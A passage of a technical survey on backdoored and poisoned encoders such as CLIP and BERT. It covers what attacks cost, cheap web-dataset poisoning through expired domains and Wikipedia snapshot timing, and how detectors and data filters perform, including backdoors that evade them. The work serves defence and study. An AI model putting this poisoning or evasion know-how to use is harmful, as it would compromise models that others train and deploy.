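The cost of creating a backdoored encoder can include computing, making poisoned examples, and getting those examples into somebody's training data. A data poisoner pays for the last two, while the victim pays for the training, which is usually by far the most expensive part. An attacker who retrains an encoder pays for the retraining, but somebody else has already paid to train the original. Researchers who study poisoning have to train the encoders themselves, so the computing costs in their papers mostly reflect the cost of studying an attack rather than carrying one out.

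### What the victim pays for training

Compute is usually measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour. Carlini and Terzis used roughly 100 GPU-hours to train each model on the 3 million pairs of Conceptual Captions, and 600 to train each model on 15 million pairs from YFCC. They ran eight V100 processors at once, so a model took about 12.5 hours on the smaller dataset and 75 hours on the larger one. In 2025, Huang and colleagues estimated that each attack took 100 GPU-hours on their 2.3 million Conceptual Captions pairs and 400 on CC12M, using the newer A100 processor.

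All four figures are between 33 and 44 GPU-hours per million pairs, so training compute rises roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. At an illustrative rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, training a model on Conceptual Captions would cost about $200, and training one on CC12M about $800. The larger CLIP model that OpenAI trained for 12 days on 256 GPUs used about 74,000 GPU-hours, which would cost nearly $150,000 at the same price. A poisoner pays none of this, so the high cost of training does not protect against poisoned data.

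A poisoner who wants to know in advance whether the attack will work needs computing power for a trial run, and measuring a success rate takes far more computing than a single attack. Carlini and Terzis used nearly 10,000 GPU-hours to compare three poisoning rates, with 32 models for each. Huang and colleagues estimate that repeating their whole study would take 6,700 GPU-hours.

### The 48-hour figure

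Feng and colleagues state that creating a backdoored encoder by contrastive learning takes 48 hours, citing Carlini and Terzis, but the figures that follow from that paper are 12.5 and 75 hours. Carlini and Terzis also calculate a total of 3 × 32 × 12 ≈ 10,000 GPU-hours for their three poisoning rates and 32 models. The product is only 1,152, so the 12 must be the hours per model on eight processors, which gives 9,216 GPU-hours. This agrees with 12.5 hours per model, not 48.

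Training a model on Conceptual Captions would take about 48 hours on two processors, a figure Feng and colleagues give without naming any hardware. It is a reasonable rough estimate for a small CLIP model, but it isn't a measurement from the cited paper.

The figure also doesn't apply to most of the backdoored encoders in their study, since they made 297 of the 333 with BadEncoder's retraining method. Even the text-on-pair encoders started from a model that OpenAI had already trained.

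### Retraining costs much less than training from nothing

Jia and colleagues trained their clean CIFAR-10 encoder for 1,000 passes through 50,000 images, then added the backdoor in 200 passes. Each pass takes about the same computing in both stages, because SimCLR processes two altered views of every image and BadEncoder processes every image with and without the trigger. Adding the backdoor therefore takes about a fifth as much computing as the clean training, plus a little more to run the fixed clean encoder for comparison. The attack also worked with 10,000 unlabelled images, which would take about a twenty-fifth as much.

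The saving in compute is much greater for a large encoder. To backdoor CLIP, Jia and colleagues made 200 passes through the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, or 10 million image presentations. A single pass through CLIP's 400 million training pairs is 40 times as many. Struppek and colleagues backdoored Stable Diffusion's text encoder in about 100 seconds on one V100. Carlini and Terzis's shortest training runs took 3,600 times as long on the same type of processor, but those runs trained both of CLIP's encoders from scratch.

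These costs are per attempt, and an attempt may not produce a working backdoor. The attacker can identify failures at little cost by testing each encoder before releasing it.

### Why training costs matter to defenders

Some detectors learn from a large collection of clean and backdoored models, which the defender must train. One is MNTD, from *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019). The defender gives every model in the collection the same ten inputs and trains a small network, the meta-classifier, to tell clean models from backdoored ones by their outputs. To check a suspect model, the defender gives it those ten inputs and passes its outputs to the meta-classifier.

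The main experiments used 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored models. If each encoder takes 48 hours, the collection takes

(2,048 + 2,048) × 48 = 196,608 hours

or about 22 years on one machine. Feng and colleagues use these numbers to argue that MNTD may be impractical for encoders. The original models were much smaller. A classifier for handwritten digits took about 12 seconds to train, so the whole preparation took about 14 hours on one graphics processor, and checking a suspect model then took under 3 milliseconds.

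The 22-year estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. Feng and colleagues describe the 4,096 models as a requirement, but MNTD already gave good results for small classifiers with 128 of each kind. The table shows how the total changes with the number of encoders and the time for each.

| Encoders | Hours per encoder | Total hours | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 48 (Feng and colleagues' figure) | 196,608 | 22 years |
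| 4,096 | 12.5 (Conceptual Captions, eight processors) | 51,200 | 5.8 years |
| 4,096 | 75 (YFCC, eight processors) | 307,200 | 35 years |
| 256 | 48 (Feng and colleagues' figure) | 12,288 | 1.4 years |
| 256 | 12.5 (Conceptual Captions, eight processors) | 3,200 | 4.4 months |

A defender can also split the 22 years of training between 100 machines and finish in about 82 days. The backdoored half doesn't have to be trained from scratch either. When Jia and colleagues adapted MNTD to encoders, they trained 200 clean encoders, then retrained each one to get a backdoored version. They also used only 2% of the original training data, or about 1,000 images. Their detector did little better than guessing, and they acknowledge that more encoders might have helped.

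For the largest encoders, the objection holds even under generous assumptions. Training just 128 clean models, each with as much compute as OpenAI's larger CLIP, would take more than 9 million GPU-hours. A defender would have to use smaller stand-ins and hope that what the meta-classifier learns from them applies to the real encoder.

### How many examples the attacker needs

The next table compares typical attacks in the four categories. A dash means that the attacker adds nothing to the victim's training data.

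| Category | Attack | What the attacker supplies | Share of training data | Computing the attacker pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-on-image | Patch on the target class (Saha and colleagues) | About 650 images | 0.5% | None |
| Image-on-image | BadEncoder (Jia and colleagues) | 1 reference image and 10,000 to 50,000 unlabelled images | – | 200 passes through these images |
| Image-on-pair | BadEncoder on CLIP (Jia and colleagues) | 1 reference image and 50,000 unlabelled images | – | 200 passes through these images |
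| Text-on-pair | False captions (Carlini and Terzis) | 300 image-text pairs | 0.01% | None |
| Text-on-text | Made-up target (Shen and colleagues) | 180,000 passages with a trigger and 100,000 without | – | Retraining BERT |

The large amount of data needed for retraining isn't expensive to collect, since the attacker can take unlabelled images or Wikipedia passages from public collections and add the trigger automatically. A few hundred poisoned pairs can be harder to supply because the attacker has to get them into somebody else's dataset.

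The number of poisoned pairs also depends on the trigger. In Huang and colleagues' attacks on CLIP, it ranged from about 230 for a patch to about 2,300 for triggers that alter the whole image.

### Does the number or the share set the cost?

These counts come from datasets of very different sizes. To estimate from them how many poisoned examples an attack on a larger dataset would need, we have to know whether success depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the dataset. For backdoors in CLIP-style models, the evidence goes up to only 3 million pairs, in Carlini and Terzis's experiment, where 300 poisoned pairs were still enough as the dataset grew.

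In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test of targeted poisoning, not of a backdoor. They simulated an attack on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. They trained one model and chose ten ImageNet classes as targets.

| Dataset | Image-text pairs | Poisoned | Share | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
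| Conceptual Captions | 3 million | 3 | 0.0001% | 40% |
| YFCC | 15 million | 15 | 0.0001% | 20% |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 1,000 | 0.00025% | 60% |

Between the first and last rows, the dataset grows 136-fold and the number of poisoned images more than 300-fold. This is closer to what we would expect if the attack needed a fixed share of the dataset than if it needed a fixed number of images. The evidence is weak, though, because the 1,000 images may be more than the attack needed, and the LAION attacker couldn't choose the captions freely.

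*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* gives the best evidence that an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned samples, however large the dataset. In its experiments, 250 documents were enough to backdoor language models of every size tested, and the same pattern held when the fine-tuning data was poisoned. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on an encoder. For a dataset the size of CLIP's, an attacker would need 300 poisoned pairs if the number is fixed, or 40,000 if it grows in proportion to the dataset.

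### Buying part of a web dataset

Even 40,000 images can be cheap to control. Large image collections are usually published as lists of web addresses and captions, because storing and sharing the pictures would be costly and raise copyright and privacy problems. Each user downloads the pictures separately, sometimes years later. By then, some of the domain names have expired, and anyone who registers one can choose which picture appears at the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the person who compiled the list and the person who downloads the pictures see different pictures.

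They found that an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year at 2023 prices, which is about 0.15 cents per image. Huang and colleagues cite the same study for a price of $10, but the study gives $60. The next table shows the share of each dataset that an attacker could control for $1,000. The shares are lower bounds, and the last column multiplies them by the size of each dataset.

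| Dataset | Images listed | On expired domains | Share available for $1,000 | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| CC12M | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,000 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 200,000 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 750,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 230,000 |

Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took almost a year to compile, and on the day of its release, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for $1,000.

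The attacker can change the pictures but not the captions, so they make a false pair by putting a new picture under a caption that describes something else. This requires enough captions about the target class whose images are hosted on domains that are for sale, and these may be hard to find for a rare class. In the LAION test, Carlini and colleagues used only captions whose images an attacker could control for $1,000.

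That test changed the answers for single images and didn't include a trigger. The claim that $60 could backdoor a web-scale encoder therefore combines the price of 0.01% of LAION-400M with the success of a patch in 0.01% of a dataset less than a hundredth the size. The claim is plausible, but neither study demonstrated it.

The attack also reaches only people who download the pictures after the attacker has bought the domains. To find out how many do, Carlini and colleagues bought some domains from each dataset and counted the requests without serving any pictures. Conceptual Captions had at least 29 downloads a month and LAION-400M at least 10. Over six months, the researchers could have poisoned more than 800 downloads across all the datasets.

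They found no sign that anyone had already done this. One domain in Conceptual Captions had a new owner and altered pictures, but the owner was only showing advertisements. A sample of several thousand LAION-400M domains contained nothing that looked malicious.

### What dataset publishers have changed

After Carlini and colleagues warned them, the publishers added SHA-256 hashes of the images to six of the ten datasets the researchers had examined: Conceptual Captions, CC12M, LAION-400M and three larger LAION collections. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file gives a different code. Software can then discard any downloaded picture that doesn't match its hash. The researchers added this check as an option to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they recorded.

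The check stops split-view poisoning for anyone who uses it, but it also rejects pictures that a website has merely resized or saved in another format. Of the 3.3 million original images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. Someone who ran the check would lose the other 1.8 million, most of them probably harmless, and a smaller dataset makes a weaker encoder. Three large datasets that appeared after the study's first version had no hashes.

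A hash check also can't detect pictures that were already harmful when the publisher collected them. The 798 birthday-cake pictures that act as an accidental trigger in Conceptual Captions would pass if they hadn't changed since.

### Access to text, and to people who download encoders

Text can be even cheaper to poison, because anyone can edit Wikipedia. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic copies of the site, and a copy made before a bad edit is undone keeps it permanently. Carlini and colleagues found that the timing of these copies was predictable, and estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The researchers made no edits themselves, and they expect limits on editing and bans to keep a real attacker well below these figures. They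 proposed copying articles in random order, or delaying each copy's release until trusted editors have had time to correct it.

Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words in BERT's training data, so an attacker could probably have reached that data at almost no cost. But no one has demonstrated a way to use such access, because the known text-on-text backdoors depend on the attacker's own loss function or on specially constructed training pairs.

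An attacker who retrains an encoder has to get people to use it, but doesn't have to plant data in anyone else's training set. Publishing a copy on GitHub, as Jia and colleagues suggest, is free. Persuading users to choose that copy over the original is harder, and Jia and colleagues don't measure how often that would happen.

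## How can a backdoored encoder be recognised without labels?

A good backdoor barely changes an encoder's accuracy on ordinary images, so measuring that accuracy is unlikely to reveal it. The best-known detectors search for a class that a small trigger can force a model to predict, but an encoder has no classes. The defender can either build a classifier on the encoder and scan the classifier, or look for signs of a backdoor in the embeddings.

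### Scanning a classifier built on the encoder

Neural Cleanse goes through a classifier's classes one at a time. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier assign images of all the other classes to it. These patches should be of similar size in a clean classifier, while the attacker's class should need a much smaller one. The method measures how far a patch stands out by

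anomaly index = |s − M| / (1.4826 · D)

where s is the size of the patch, M is the median size over all classes and D is the median distance of the sizes from M. An index above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor. If M is 60 pixels, D is 5 and one class needs only 20 pixels, that class has an index of 5.4.

ABS, another scanner, looks for neurons that push the classifier towards one class whatever the image shows. It reconstructs a trigger from them and flags the classifier if that trigger works more than 88% of the time.

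Feng and colleagues tried both scanners on three classifiers built on one backdoored encoder, whose target was a picture of the digit one from SVHN. Both flagged the SVHN classifier, and the trigger ABS produced for it worked every time. Neither flagged the classifiers for STL-10 or traffic signs, which have no class for the digit one. The researchers conclude that a defender would need to know which task the attacker intended and have data for it. A vision-language model may have no list of classes to search, because the attacker can target the features of one particular picture, as Liu and Zhang point out.

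Other tests show that having the right class isn't enough. The table gives Neural Cleanse's index for classifiers built on backdoored encoders. The two attacks that only poison data are Saha and colleagues' patch and CTRL's ripple.

| Tested by | Attack | Classifier | Has the target class | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | BadEncoder | SVHN | Yes | 2.18 |
| Feng and colleagues | BadEncoder | STL-10 | No | 1.23 |
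| Feng and colleagues | BadEncoder | Traffic signs | No | 1.49 |
| Jia and colleagues | BadEncoder | SVHN | Yes | 1.34 |
| Jia and colleagues | BadEncoder | STL-10 | Yes | 1.25 |
| Jia and colleagues | BadEncoder | Traffic signs | Yes | 1.94 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Patch | CIFAR-10 | Yes | 2.05 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Patch | STL-10 | Yes | 1.42 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Patch | Traffic signs | No | 1.68 |
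| Zheng and colleagues | CTRL | CIFAR-10 | Yes | 1.52 |

The last four rows come from *SSL-Cleanse* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2023). The target was "airplane", which is also a class in STL-10, yet the STL-10 classifier had a lower index than the traffic-sign classifier, which has no airplane class. Jia and colleagues gave Neural Cleanse the right task in all three of their tests, and it failed to detect any of the backdoors. Their SVHN result contradicts that of Feng and colleagues, who used the same target class, and neither team explains why.

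Detection also depends on how the model was trained. When Li and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10 with a patch trigger, Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor in a supervised classifier, with an average index of 4.57, but missed it in one built with SimCLR, with an average of 1.09. When the trigger was a ripple, it missed the backdoor in both, with averages of 1.47 and 0.72 respectively.

MNTD, a detector that learns from a collection of clean and backdoored models, did no better. Jia and colleagues trained 50 versions of its meta-classifier and tested each on ten clean and ten backdoored classifiers. Every version scored exactly 50%, the score it would get by giving the same answer every time. They suspect that MNTD failed because BadEncoder does not tamper with the classifier's own training. Their adaptation of MNTD for encoders averaged 52%, but that test used only six encoders, so one more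 correct answer would raise a version's score by 17 points.

These scanners can be used with zero-shot classification once somebody has written down the class names. The text embeddings then act as a linear classifier, and a scanner can search for a trigger for each name. Feng and colleagues' claim that the scanners can't be used because there is no classifier to scan is therefore too strong. The main difficulty is that the defender doesn't know which names to write down.

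### DECREE searches for the crowding

Feng and colleagues' detector, DECREE, works without information about the target. It relies on a backdoored encoder producing similar embeddings for images that contain the trigger. The average similarity between these embeddings was 0.99 in a backdoored encoder and 0.29 in a clean one. A large enough patch can produce similar embeddings in any encoder because it covers everything that distinguishes the images, so DECREE measures the size of the smallest patch that has this effect.

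The defender needs the encoder and a set of unlabelled images, 1,000 in the main experiments. The search starts from a random pattern t and a random mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. DECREE combines them with every image x to make

x′ = m · x + (1 − m) · t

The detection method passes the altered images through the encoder and calculates the average cosine similarity between their embeddings. It then adjusts the mask and the pattern to make the patch smaller while keeping the similarity above 0.99.

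The paper's notation contains a mistake at this point. In the formula, m = 1 keeps the original pixel and m = 0 replaces it, but the paper then minimises the sum of m, as if m marked the replaced pixels. Taken literally, the best solution would be m = 0 everywhere. Every image would turn into the same pattern, the similarity would be 1 and the sum would be zero, for clean and backdoored encoders alike. The reported results rule out that the search actually worked this way. Writing r = 1 − m for the share of each pixel that the pattern replaces, the problem should be

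minimise Σ r

subject to avg cos( E(x′), E(y′) ) > 0.99

where E is the encoder, x and y are images from the set, and x′ = (1 − r) · x + r · t.

DECREE then divides the size of the patch by the size of the largest possible input, so that one threshold works for images of different resolutions. It flags the encoder if the result is below 0.1, which roughly means the patch covers less than a tenth of the image.

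The patch DECREE finds needn't match the attacker's. When the real trigger was a white square covering 9.8% of the image, DECREE's patches had an average score of 0.037. Feng and colleagues explain that the encoder learns only part of the trigger, so part of the square is enough to activate the backdoor.

DECREE needs one search per encoder, whereas Neural Cleanse needs one per class. DECREE checked each CIFAR-10 encoder in 15 to 20 seconds. The other two scanners took about 3 to 10 minutes, plus more than an hour to train the classifier they scan.

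### Results on 444 encoders

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 333 backdoored and 111 clean encoders, using the same threshold throughout.

| Category | Backdoored encoders found | Clean encoders wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Image-on-image | 261 of 261 | 2 of 87 |
| Image-on-pair | 36 of 36 | 0 of 12 |
| Text-on-pair | 33 of 36 | 0 of 12 |

Overall, DECREE classified 439 encoders correctly, or 98.9%. The three backdoored encoders it missed were all text-on-pair encoders with the SVHN target "one". It found nine of the twelve backdoored encoders in that group and passed all twelve clean ones, which gives the 87.5% accuracy in the paper. This figure overstates how well it protects a defender, since it missed a quarter of the backdoors in that group.

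Feng and colleagues say caption targets are harder to detect because each target has several captions. An image target is a single point in embedding space, while "a photo of a one" and "a blurry photo of a one" have different embeddings, so the triggered images are less tightly packed. This may be part of the reason, but DECREE detected all 24 "truck" and "priority" encoders, which used the same caption templates. The strength of the backdoors could also have contributed. The researchers required encoders with image targets to reach a 99% attack success rate, but accepted text-on-pair encoders with a z-score above 2.5, about half the score Carlini and Terzis measured for successful backdoors.

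A slightly higher threshold would have separated the clean and backdoored text-on-pair encoders. But a defender would have to choose that threshold before knowing which encoders were backdoored, and might not know the attack category either.

The detector doesn't depend much on the images it is given. The average score for one set of backdoored encoders was 0.037 with 1,000 images and 0.034 with 50. It also separated clean from backdoored CIFAR-10 encoders using images from STL-10, so a defender doesn't need the original training data. It flagged square triggers of every colour, position and texture the researchers tried, including some that covered 19% of the image.

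### What DECREE misses

DECREE did best on encoders with image targets, all of which came from attackers who controlled the retraining. It does much worse on encoders trained on poisoned images. Feng and colleagues report scores of about 0.23 for both Saha and colleagues' patch attack and CTRL, more than twice the threshold below which DECREE flags an encoder. It narrowly flagged CorruptEncoder, with a score of about 0.08, and missed Noisy Alignment on ImageNet-100.

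Feng and colleagues attribute the failure on the patch attack to its low success rate, which was below 10% in their test. They had designed DECREE for attacks that succeed at least 99% of the time. They attribute the failure on CTRL to its ripple, which covers the whole image, while DECREE looks for a small patch.

Triggered images also cluster densely when the attacker only poisons data. Li and colleagues measured an average distance of 0 between triggered images, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with at least 0.56 within every class of clean images. DECREE's assumption about embeddings therefore seems to hold more widely than its assumption about triggers, so a detector that searched for other kinds of trigger might find backdoors that DECREE misses.

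In Feng and colleagues' experiments, training the encoder to evade detection by DECREE made the attack much less successful. However, Liu and Zhang report that BadVision evaded DECREE and still worked.

### A trigger for every cluster

SSL-Cleanse, a detector by Zheng and colleagues, is meant for the two attacks that DECREE misses. Because there are no labels to define classes, the defender runs images through the encoder and clusters their embeddings, then searches for a trigger for each cluster, much as Neural Cleanse does for each class.

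The number of groups has to come from the data. For each possible number, the method calculates how well every image fits its group:

fit = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the image's average distance to the rest of its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. If a is 2 and b is 8, the fit is 0.75. SSL-Cleanse smooths the average fit over neighbouring numbers of groups and picks the point where the curve bends. On ImageNet-100 this gave 100 groups, which is the true number of classes. Without the smoothing it gave 20, and detection accuracy was about 30 points lower.

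The detector then runs two searches for each group. Both look for a trigger that moves images from other groups close to this one. The first keeps the trigger's area small, while the second keeps its total strength low and so can find a faint ripple across the whole picture. SSL-Cleanse flags the encoder if any group's trigger is unusually small or weak by Neural Cleanse's anomaly index.

Zheng and colleagues tested it on 1,200 encoders, half of them backdoored, and report an accuracy of 81.3%. Their results, added up across the training methods and datasets, are as follows.

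| Attack | Backdoored encoders found | Clean encoders wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Patch on the target class | 207 of 300 (69%) | 36 of 300 (12%) |
| CTRL | 243 of 300 (81%) | 38 of 300 (13%) |

Zheng and colleagues report that DECREE is about 50% accurate on such attacks, the same as guessing when half the encoders are backdoored. SSL-Cleanse is clearly more accurate, but the patch attacks it was tested on may have been easier to detect, since their success rates were 32% to 48%, compared with less than 10% for the one that DECREE missed. SSL-Cleanse also needs more data. Its main results used 10% of the training images, without labels, and its accuracy on CTRL with BYOL fell from 80% to 71% when it used 5% of the CIFAR-10 images.

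False alarms are a bigger problem in practice than in the experiment because most published encoders are presumably clean. If 10 of 1,000 encoders had a backdoor, SSL-Cleanse would find seven or eight of them and wrongly flag about 120 others, so only about 6% of its warnings would be right. DECREE, at its rate of 2 false alarms in 111, would wrongly flag about 18, so roughly a third of its warnings would be right if the backdoors were of the kind it can find. A warning from either detector is a reason to investigate an encoder or choose another, but not proof of a backdoor.

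The two detectors also cover different attacks. Zheng and colleagues didn't aim to detect BadEncoder, and they didn't test their detector on BadEncoder or CLIP. A defender who doesn't know how an encoder was attacked would have to run both detectors and accept the false alarms from both.

### Scanning CLIP with a list of class names

*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer detector that uses class names to look for triggers in CLIP models. It considers a company that pays a provider to adapt CLIP to the company's task. The provider leaves both encoders unchanged and trains a small network that adjusts the text prompts for each image. A backdoor can sit entirely in this small network, so scanning the image encoder can't find it.

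CLIP-Inspector takes each class name c in turn and searches for a faint change δ to the image that minimises

loss = −avg [ s(x + δ, c) − max s(x + δ, c′) ]

where s is the similarity between an image and a class description, and the maximum is over all the other class names c′. The change may alter each colour value by at most 4 steps out of 255. The search uses 1,000 unlabelled images that belong to none of the classes, so a trigger that turns nearly all of them into one class is suspicious. The detector scores each class by how often its trigger works and how low the loss gets, then flags the model if one class is at least two standard deviations above the average.

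CLIP-Inspector was right about 47 of 50 models, finding 38 of the 40 backdoors and wrongly flagging one of the ten clean models. Its area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random backdoored model is rated more suspicious than a random clean one, was 0.973. Neural Cleanse scored 0.495, no better than guessing. It was unlikely to do well in this test because it looks for small patches, and most of the triggers covered the whole image.

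The three errors were on tasks where the classifier performed poorly, such as telling types of aircraft apart. Ten clean models are also too few for a reliable false-alarm rate, and the rate probably depends on the list of classes. If the scores of 50 classes in a clean model were independent and normally distributed, the highest would pass the threshold about 68% of the time. The real scores evidently have fewer extremes, but Jindal and colleagues recommend setting the threshold with models already known to be clean or poisoned.

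They also ran a small test of backdoors in the encoder itself. They retrained CLIP's image encoder with three different blended triggers, and the unchanged detector told the clean and poisoned models apart. This supports the idea that a defender can scan CLIP without labelled images once the class names are fixed. However, the list of class names always included the attacker's class, and someone checking a general-purpose encoder can't ensure that. Scanning 50 classes took under an hour on one A100. At the same pace, 1,000 classes would take up to 20 hours, and the list might still omit the attacker's class.

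*Lie Detector* (2025) is another detector tested on CLIP. Its experiments use a default poisoning rate of 10%, a thousand times Carlini and Terzis's 0.01%, so they don't establish whether it would find a backdoor planted with so few poisoned examples.

### Finding a text backdoor without finding the word

DECREE can't search for text triggers because it has to adjust a trigger gradually, and words can't be changed that way. *LMSanitator* (Wei, Meng and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by searching for the backdoor's effect on the output instead. It is designed to detect attacks like that of Shen and colleagues, in which each trigger makes a text encoder produce a list of numbers chosen by the attacker.

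The defender inserts seven adjustable vectors among the word vectors of ordinary sentences. These vectors needn't correspond to any real words. The search changes them to meet two goals:

- The encoder's output should move far from its output for the same sentence without the insertion.
- The outputs for different sentences should become alike.

The second goal is the same crowding that DECREE tests for. If the search meets both goals and the inserted vectors stay within the range of real word vectors, the detector reports a backdoor. After each success, an extra loss term steers the next search away from outputs already found.

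LMSanitator correctly classified 92.8% of 480 clean and 480 backdoored versions of BERT and RoBERTa. It wrongly flagged 29 clean models, or 6%. It missed 2 of 120 models with Shen and colleagues' attack on the CLS output, and 19 of 120 with the version that changes the output for every token. Accuracy was 98% for the smaller BERT and 85% for the larger RoBERTa, where the search failed to converge more often.

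Wei and colleagues also ran the detector on two backdoored models that other researchers had published on Hugging Face. Each model had six triggers. After 1,000 rounds of searching, the detector had found the outputs for all six triggers in one model and for five in the other.

The detector needs 2,000 ordinary sentences and no labels. To set its thresholds, Wei and colleagues made five backdoored models of each type, which is practical because poisoning the smaller RoBERTa took less than 25 minutes on one graphics processor. The method isn't designed for RIPPLe, which ties the trigger to a label and so has no made-up output for the detector to find. Wei and colleagues didn't test it on contrastively trained text encoders such as CLIP's, although BadCSE's targeted attack and Struppek and colleagues' attack also give triggered texts a chosen embedding.

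### Checking the inputs instead

Much of the work since 2024 deals with the easier question of whether a particular image contains a trigger, given a suspect encoder. *DeDe* (2024), Huang and colleagues' BackdoorIDS and *DEFUSE* (2026) all present ways to answer it.

An older method of this kind, STRIP, needs a downstream classifier. It overlays other pictures on the input and checks whether the prediction stays the same, as it should if a strong trigger controls it. STRIP failed on an encoder that Li and colleagues had poisoned with a ripple. When set to reject 1% of clean images, it caught 1.1% of triggered ones, about what random rejection would achieve.

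The newer methods work from embeddings, so they need no classifier. DEFUSE, for example, generates a picture from an image's embedding and compares its meaning with that of the original. If an image of a ship with a trigger patch has the embedding of a truck, the generated picture should show a truck, and the mismatch reveals the trigger. The defender doesn't need to know about the attack or the training data, but needs other models, such as Stable Diffusion and DINOv2, and these must be trustworthy.

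Such a check can protect a running system, including against triggers that DECREE can't find. It is less useful for deciding whether to adopt an encoder. A long period without alarms doesn't show that the encoder is clean, because the attacker may not have used the trigger yet.

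## Can poisoned pairs be filtered out, or a backdoored encoder repaired?

A defender can remove poisoned examples before training, repair the encoder's weights after training, or reject suspicious inputs when the encoder is in use. Only the organisation that trains the encoder can filter the data, so filtering is not an option for someone who downloads an encoder that an attacker has retrained.

Researchers have tested almost all of the defences below only on the text-on-pair category, with triggers in the images. Saha and colleagues proposed a separate repair, distillation, for encoders trained on images alone.

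### Poisoned images have few close neighbours

To separate poisoned pairs from clean ones, Huang and colleagues (2025) train a CLIP model on the suspect data and use the resulting backdoored model to embed every image. They then measure each image's distance to its 16th nearest neighbour in a random batch of other images. This distance is unusually large for poisoned images.

The result is consistent with the finding that triggered images form a dense cluster, because the cluster lies far from the clean images and a random batch rarely contains more than one of its members. If 0.01% of the pairs are poisoned and a poisoned image appears in a batch of 1,024, the chance that the other 1,023 images are all clean is 0.9999¹⁰²³, or about 90%. The poisoned image's 16th nearest neighbour is then a distant clean image.

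Some clean images also have distant neighbours because they show something rare. A better score therefore compares an image with its surroundings:

score(q) = average of d(q) / d(o) over the 16 nearest neighbours o

where d is the distance from an image to its own 16th neighbour. If d is 0.8 for the image and 0.4 for each of its neighbours, the score is 2. An image in an evenly sparse region scores about 1. For filtering, Huang and colleagues used a version called DAO, which raises each ratio to a power that depends on how many dimensions the data fills locally. With an estimate of three dimensions, the score of 2 becomes 8.

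### Why detectors for supervised learning do worse

Many detectors of poisoned examples need class labels, which a captioned web dataset doesn't have. Huang and colleagues tested two that can run without labels, Anti-Backdoor Learning and Cognitive Distillation. The first is based on loss. The second searches for the smallest part of an image that gives the same output as the whole image. If a patch controls the output, that part should be very small.

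The table gives the area under the ROC curve for telling poisoned pairs from clean ones; random guessing would give 50%. The first three columns of results are for ResNet-50.

| Trigger | Anti-Backdoor Learning | Cognitive Distillation | DAO | DAO with ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 27.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% | 95.3% |
| Patch, captions unchanged | 63.5% | 48.7% | 97.1% | 70.8% |
| Slight warping | 56.1% | 99.2% | 99.9% | 95.6% |
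| Faint overlaid picture | 60.1% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 84.5% |

Anti-Backdoor Learning did poorly because a pair's loss in contrastive training also depends on the other pairs in the batch. Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) adapted the method to CLIP in *CleanCLIP* and had similar trouble. The adapted method detected 65% of 1,500 patched pairs with false captions, but only 3 of 1,500 when the captions were unchanged.

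Cognitive Distillation did well with ResNet-50 when the captions were false. Huang and colleagues suggest that false captions written from one template act much like a class label, while unchanged captions are too varied to do so. Cognitive Distillation scored only 8.4% for the patch on ViT-B/16, and DAO was also less accurate on that network, so a detector's success on one network is weak evidence that it will work on another. The researchers therefore recommend cleaning the data with a ResNet-50 model, whatever encoder the defender plans to train.

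### What filtering removes and what it costs

DAO scores 99.86% for the patch, but a defender still can't use it to remove only the poison. On average, 0.14% of clean pairs look more suspicious than a poisoned one. In a dataset of 2.3 million pairs, that is about 3,200 clean pairs, compared with about 230 poisoned ones.

Huang and colleagues therefore removed the most suspicious 10% of the data and trained a new model on the rest. The attack success rate fell below 1% for most triggers and was slightly higher for the colour filter and for a combination of three triggers with different targets. Removing 1% was enough for the patch, and 5% for the other triggers. Accuracy hardly changed, partly because many of the removed pairs were already useless. Some were placeholders for images that were no longer available, still paired with the original captions.

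The method requires no clean data and no knowledge of the trigger, the target or the poisoning rate. Scoring took 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs, compared with 4.1 hours for Anti-Backdoor Learning and 11.2 hours for Cognitive Distillation. But scoring needs embeddings from a model trained on the suspect data. Training that model took about 100 GPU-hours, and training the clean replacement takes nearly as long. At the same GPU time per pair, the first model alone would take 13,000 to 18,000 GPU-hours to train on 400 million pairs.

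### What conformal prediction guarantees

A filter can also check whether each caption fits its image. A caption about bananas is a poor fit for a photograph of a deer, but many unpoisoned captions on the web also fit their images poorly, so any fixed cut-off misclassifies some pairs. Chen and colleagues present a filter called CASCADE in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*. It classifies the clear cases first and applies a statistical test to the rest.

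In the first stage, a captioning model turns each image's embedding into a text embedding that describes the picture. CASCADE then calculates

difference = | cos(image, generated text) − cos(image, actual caption) |

It accepts pairs that clearly belong to the group with the smallest differences and sets aside the 100 pairs with the largest differences as probably poisoned.

The second stage relies on poisoned captions resembling one another, since they all name the attacker's class. CASCADE gives each undecided caption a strangeness score, which is 1 minus its average similarity to the 100 captions set aside. The scores of those 100 are calculated in the same way, each against the other 99. The test is

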